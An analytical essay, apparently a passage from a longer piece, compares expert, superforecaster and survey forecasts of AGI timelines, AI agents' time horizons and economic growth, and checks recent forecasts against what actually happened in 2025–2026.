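The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months, the rate in METR's original paper. They then expected it to reach eight hours by mid-2030, which would slow the doubling time to 34 months. If the seven-month rate continued, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may not have checked their long-range answer against their short-range one.

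These answers imply that the experts expect agents to complete a working day's software task with 80% reliability about 20 years before AGI, and that the superforecasters expect this 19 years before AGI. Most people would need a success rate well above 80% to leave an agent unsupervised.

### Automated research in 2027 and AGI in 2050

The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. That forecast is compatible with the panel's median of 2050 for AGI, because a SAR only has to do AI research. The panel's AGI has to succeed in every office occupation, so the hardest one determines the date. If AI had a 98% chance of meeting the standard in each of GDPval's 44 occupations, independently of the others, it would have only a 41% chance of meeting it in all of them. In reality, success in one occupation makes success in others more likely, but requiring success in all of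 them still makes the date later.

An AI company could also use a SAR internally for years without offering it for sale, and the panel wouldn't count it. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, while the panel's question has no such condition.

Asking about the panel's future opinion may add a further delay if members keep finding reasons to withhold the label. An earlier LEAP question, about progress by 2030, caused more serious confusion. Unlike the AGI question, which asks for a probability, it asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. A critic quoted in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the answers might not be probabilities. Someone who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 30%, even if they were also certain that the majority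 would choose something else.

Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Futures forecasters also give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, and such AI would probably nearly meet the panel's definition of AGI once it was on sale at an acceptable price. The panel's experts gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. They answered before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, which may have changed some minds, but the two groups already disagreed widely before then.

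Forecasters probably disagree about how much automated research would speed up progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. When asked to assume that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters raised their estimates, but only to 18%. Most apparently thought that even highly autonomous research agents would probably not triple the pace of progress.

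METR estimates that Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that these probabilities may be too low. But forecasters in the pilot study were asked about two years of progress, and one company's recent pace doesn't show that the acceleration will last that long.

### Tasks and occupations

The best-known surveys of AI researchers show how much wording can change a date. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart and their colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. AI Impacts, the group that runs the surveys, defines the two milestones as follows:

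- High-level machine intelligence is AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labor is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

These are the medians from that survey and the one in 2022, based on figures from Sarma and colleagues:

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
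|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the 2023 survey's forecast for AI that can do every occupation was 69 years later than its forecast for AI that can do every task. Different people answered the two questions, so individual researchers weren't necessarily contradicting themselves.

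Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. The definition requires only that machines "could be built", though some respondents may have read it as including deployment. Another possible explanation is that respondents pictured a "task" as something short and well defined, such as writing a summary, and an "occupation" as everything a surgeon or a manager is responsible for. In that case, the question about occupations might have made them think more about judgment, context and long-term reliability. The survey didn't test this.

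The gap was much smaller for early dates. The researchers gave AI a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027 and the same chance of doing every occupation by 2037. The wording therefore matters less to people preparing for the chance that the milestone comes soon than to people who want to know when it is likely.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions with equal weight. It gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The experts disagreed widely about 2048, with a quarter giving a probability of 1% or less and another quarter giving 60% or more.

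Cotra (2026) writes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that even for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks almost quadrupled the median, from 24 years to 93.

### What would happen to growth

Forecasts of economic growth combine a guess about AI's abilities with a guess about how firms will use them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, separated the two guesses. It surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public.

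The median respondent in every group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical government and private forecasts of 2% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and even moderate progress meant that AI could do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days.

In the survey's rapid-progress scenario, AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Autonomous AI researchers would finish years of work in months or days, and robots could help in any home or factory. An ability counted as achieved only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The scenario therefore includes both economic AGI and a high degree of reliable autonomy.

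Even in this scenario, the experts expected annual growth of only about 4%, and the economists expected 3.5%. Labor-force participation would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and AI would cause about half of that decline, or around 10 million lost jobs.

Growth of 4% a year instead of 2.5% would make the economy about a third larger after 20 years. At that rate, AI would take about 48 years to double output compared with the slower path. If AI could eventually do much more than that, the experts must expect a very long lag between what it can do and what it adds to output. Alternatively, they may think that shortages of energy, equipment or something else AI can't quickly supply will keep its contribution small. The economists mentioned adoption lags, infrastructure bottlenecks and policy responses among their reasons for expecting growth close to historical trends.

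Growth of 4% would also be below the 5% that Erdil and Barnett used to define a transformed economy. So even if economic AGI arrived by 2030, these experts might not expect the transformation that Erdil and Barnett were debating.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected highly capable AI to have different effects, and less because they expected it to arrive at different times.

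By contrast, a survey by Anthropic suggests that US adults and the company's staff disagree much more about AI than about how the labor market would respond to it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked both groups similar questions. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four fifths of the work they do now, but only 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar.

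The two findings are compatible. The experts nearly all expect substantial AI progress, so their views of the economy account for more of the variation among them. Anthropic's staff and the public, by contrast, start from very different views of AI.

Sacher and colleagues also fed people's answers into Anthropic's economic model. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the answers implied median GDP growth in 2030 of 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff. The public's figure is more than twice the 2.5% that Karger and colleagues got when they asked a different sample directly. People may not have worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or the model may turn those beliefs into growth too quickly. The survey asked what AI would be able to do, not what employers would let it do.

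### The record so far

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd is a LEAP panelist who argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard problems with known answers) | 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
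| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panelists) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
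| Effect on GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect |

Todd's own forecasts on the first two tests were more optimistic than most panelists', so the typical panelist missed by even more.

The time-horizon result needs a small correction. On May 8, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, which passed the public's median forecast of 3 hours but not the experts' 3.4 or the superforecasters' 3.5. METR's November results probably passed all three, since a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours on the curve used earlier. The panel made these forecasts only weeks before the Mythos result, and some members could have seen it before answering. Their failure to anticipate the next model is weak evidence of how well they can forecast 20 years ahead.

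The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. LEAP's experts had done better, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd had given only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

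Todd says his earlier forecasts were too low partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. If other forecasters did the same, their misses on several tests repeat one mistake and are weaker evidence of a general bias than they seem.

The other is that he had treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Adding two points every year would give 12% four years later, but if the odds of success double every year, the score will be about 40%.

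Company leaders were usually too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd estimates that when they predicted something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked quite well. He chose which forecasts to review, though, and many of them concern tests with clear answers, where AI has advanced fastest.

### Do these misses bring autonomy or economic AGI closer?

The forecasters' errors were large on benchmarks, smaller on use and revenue, and not yet visible in GDP. FrontierMath scores arrived more than three years earlier than Todd expected, while the share of work done with AI's help was only 1.7 percentage points higher than most panelists expected. Moving every AI milestone three years earlier because of the benchmark results would ignore this difference.

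However, the correct forecasts about GDP only weakly support late AGI dates. If AI made the extra 1.7% of work 30% more productive, total output would rise by only about 0.5%. Ordinary economic changes could easily hide an effect of that size, so forecasters could have predicted GDP correctly even if they were badly wrong about AI.

The panel's error on time horizons is the most relevant to autonomy because it concerns whether agents can finish longer tasks. It is good evidence that agents will be able to work alone on well-specified software projects sooner than the panel expected, but much weaker evidence about tasks without automatic checks or about success rates above 80%.

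FrontierMath results alone would be weak evidence about autonomy, since the problems have known answers. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving such problems and having new insights. The Millennium Prize result suggests that this gap was small, at least in mathematics. That strengthens Patel's argument that AI could soon automate AI research, where progress is also relatively easy to measure. It is weaker evidence that AI could run an office, where people can't check most decisions the way they can check a proof.

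Tests on ordinary work are more relevant to economic AGI. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. He predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Eight months later, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested newer models on a larger set of the group's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average.

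The larger collection makes the two results hard to compare, but the newer score suggests that forecasters may be underestimating progress on office work too. The 65% score measures how much of the grading rubric the models satisfied, so a model could meet two thirds of the requirements on every task without finishing any of them. An employee might still save time by starting from that work and completing the rest.

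The panel has already raised its estimate of AI's impact by 2040. On a 10-point scale, the experts who answered both surveys moved from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. AI researchers' median forecast for when AI will do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. If forecasters had already taken all the evidence into account, their next revision should be as likely to move the date later as earlier. A long run of revisions in the same direction would suggest that 2050 is still too late, but so far only a few of those revisions are independent of one another.
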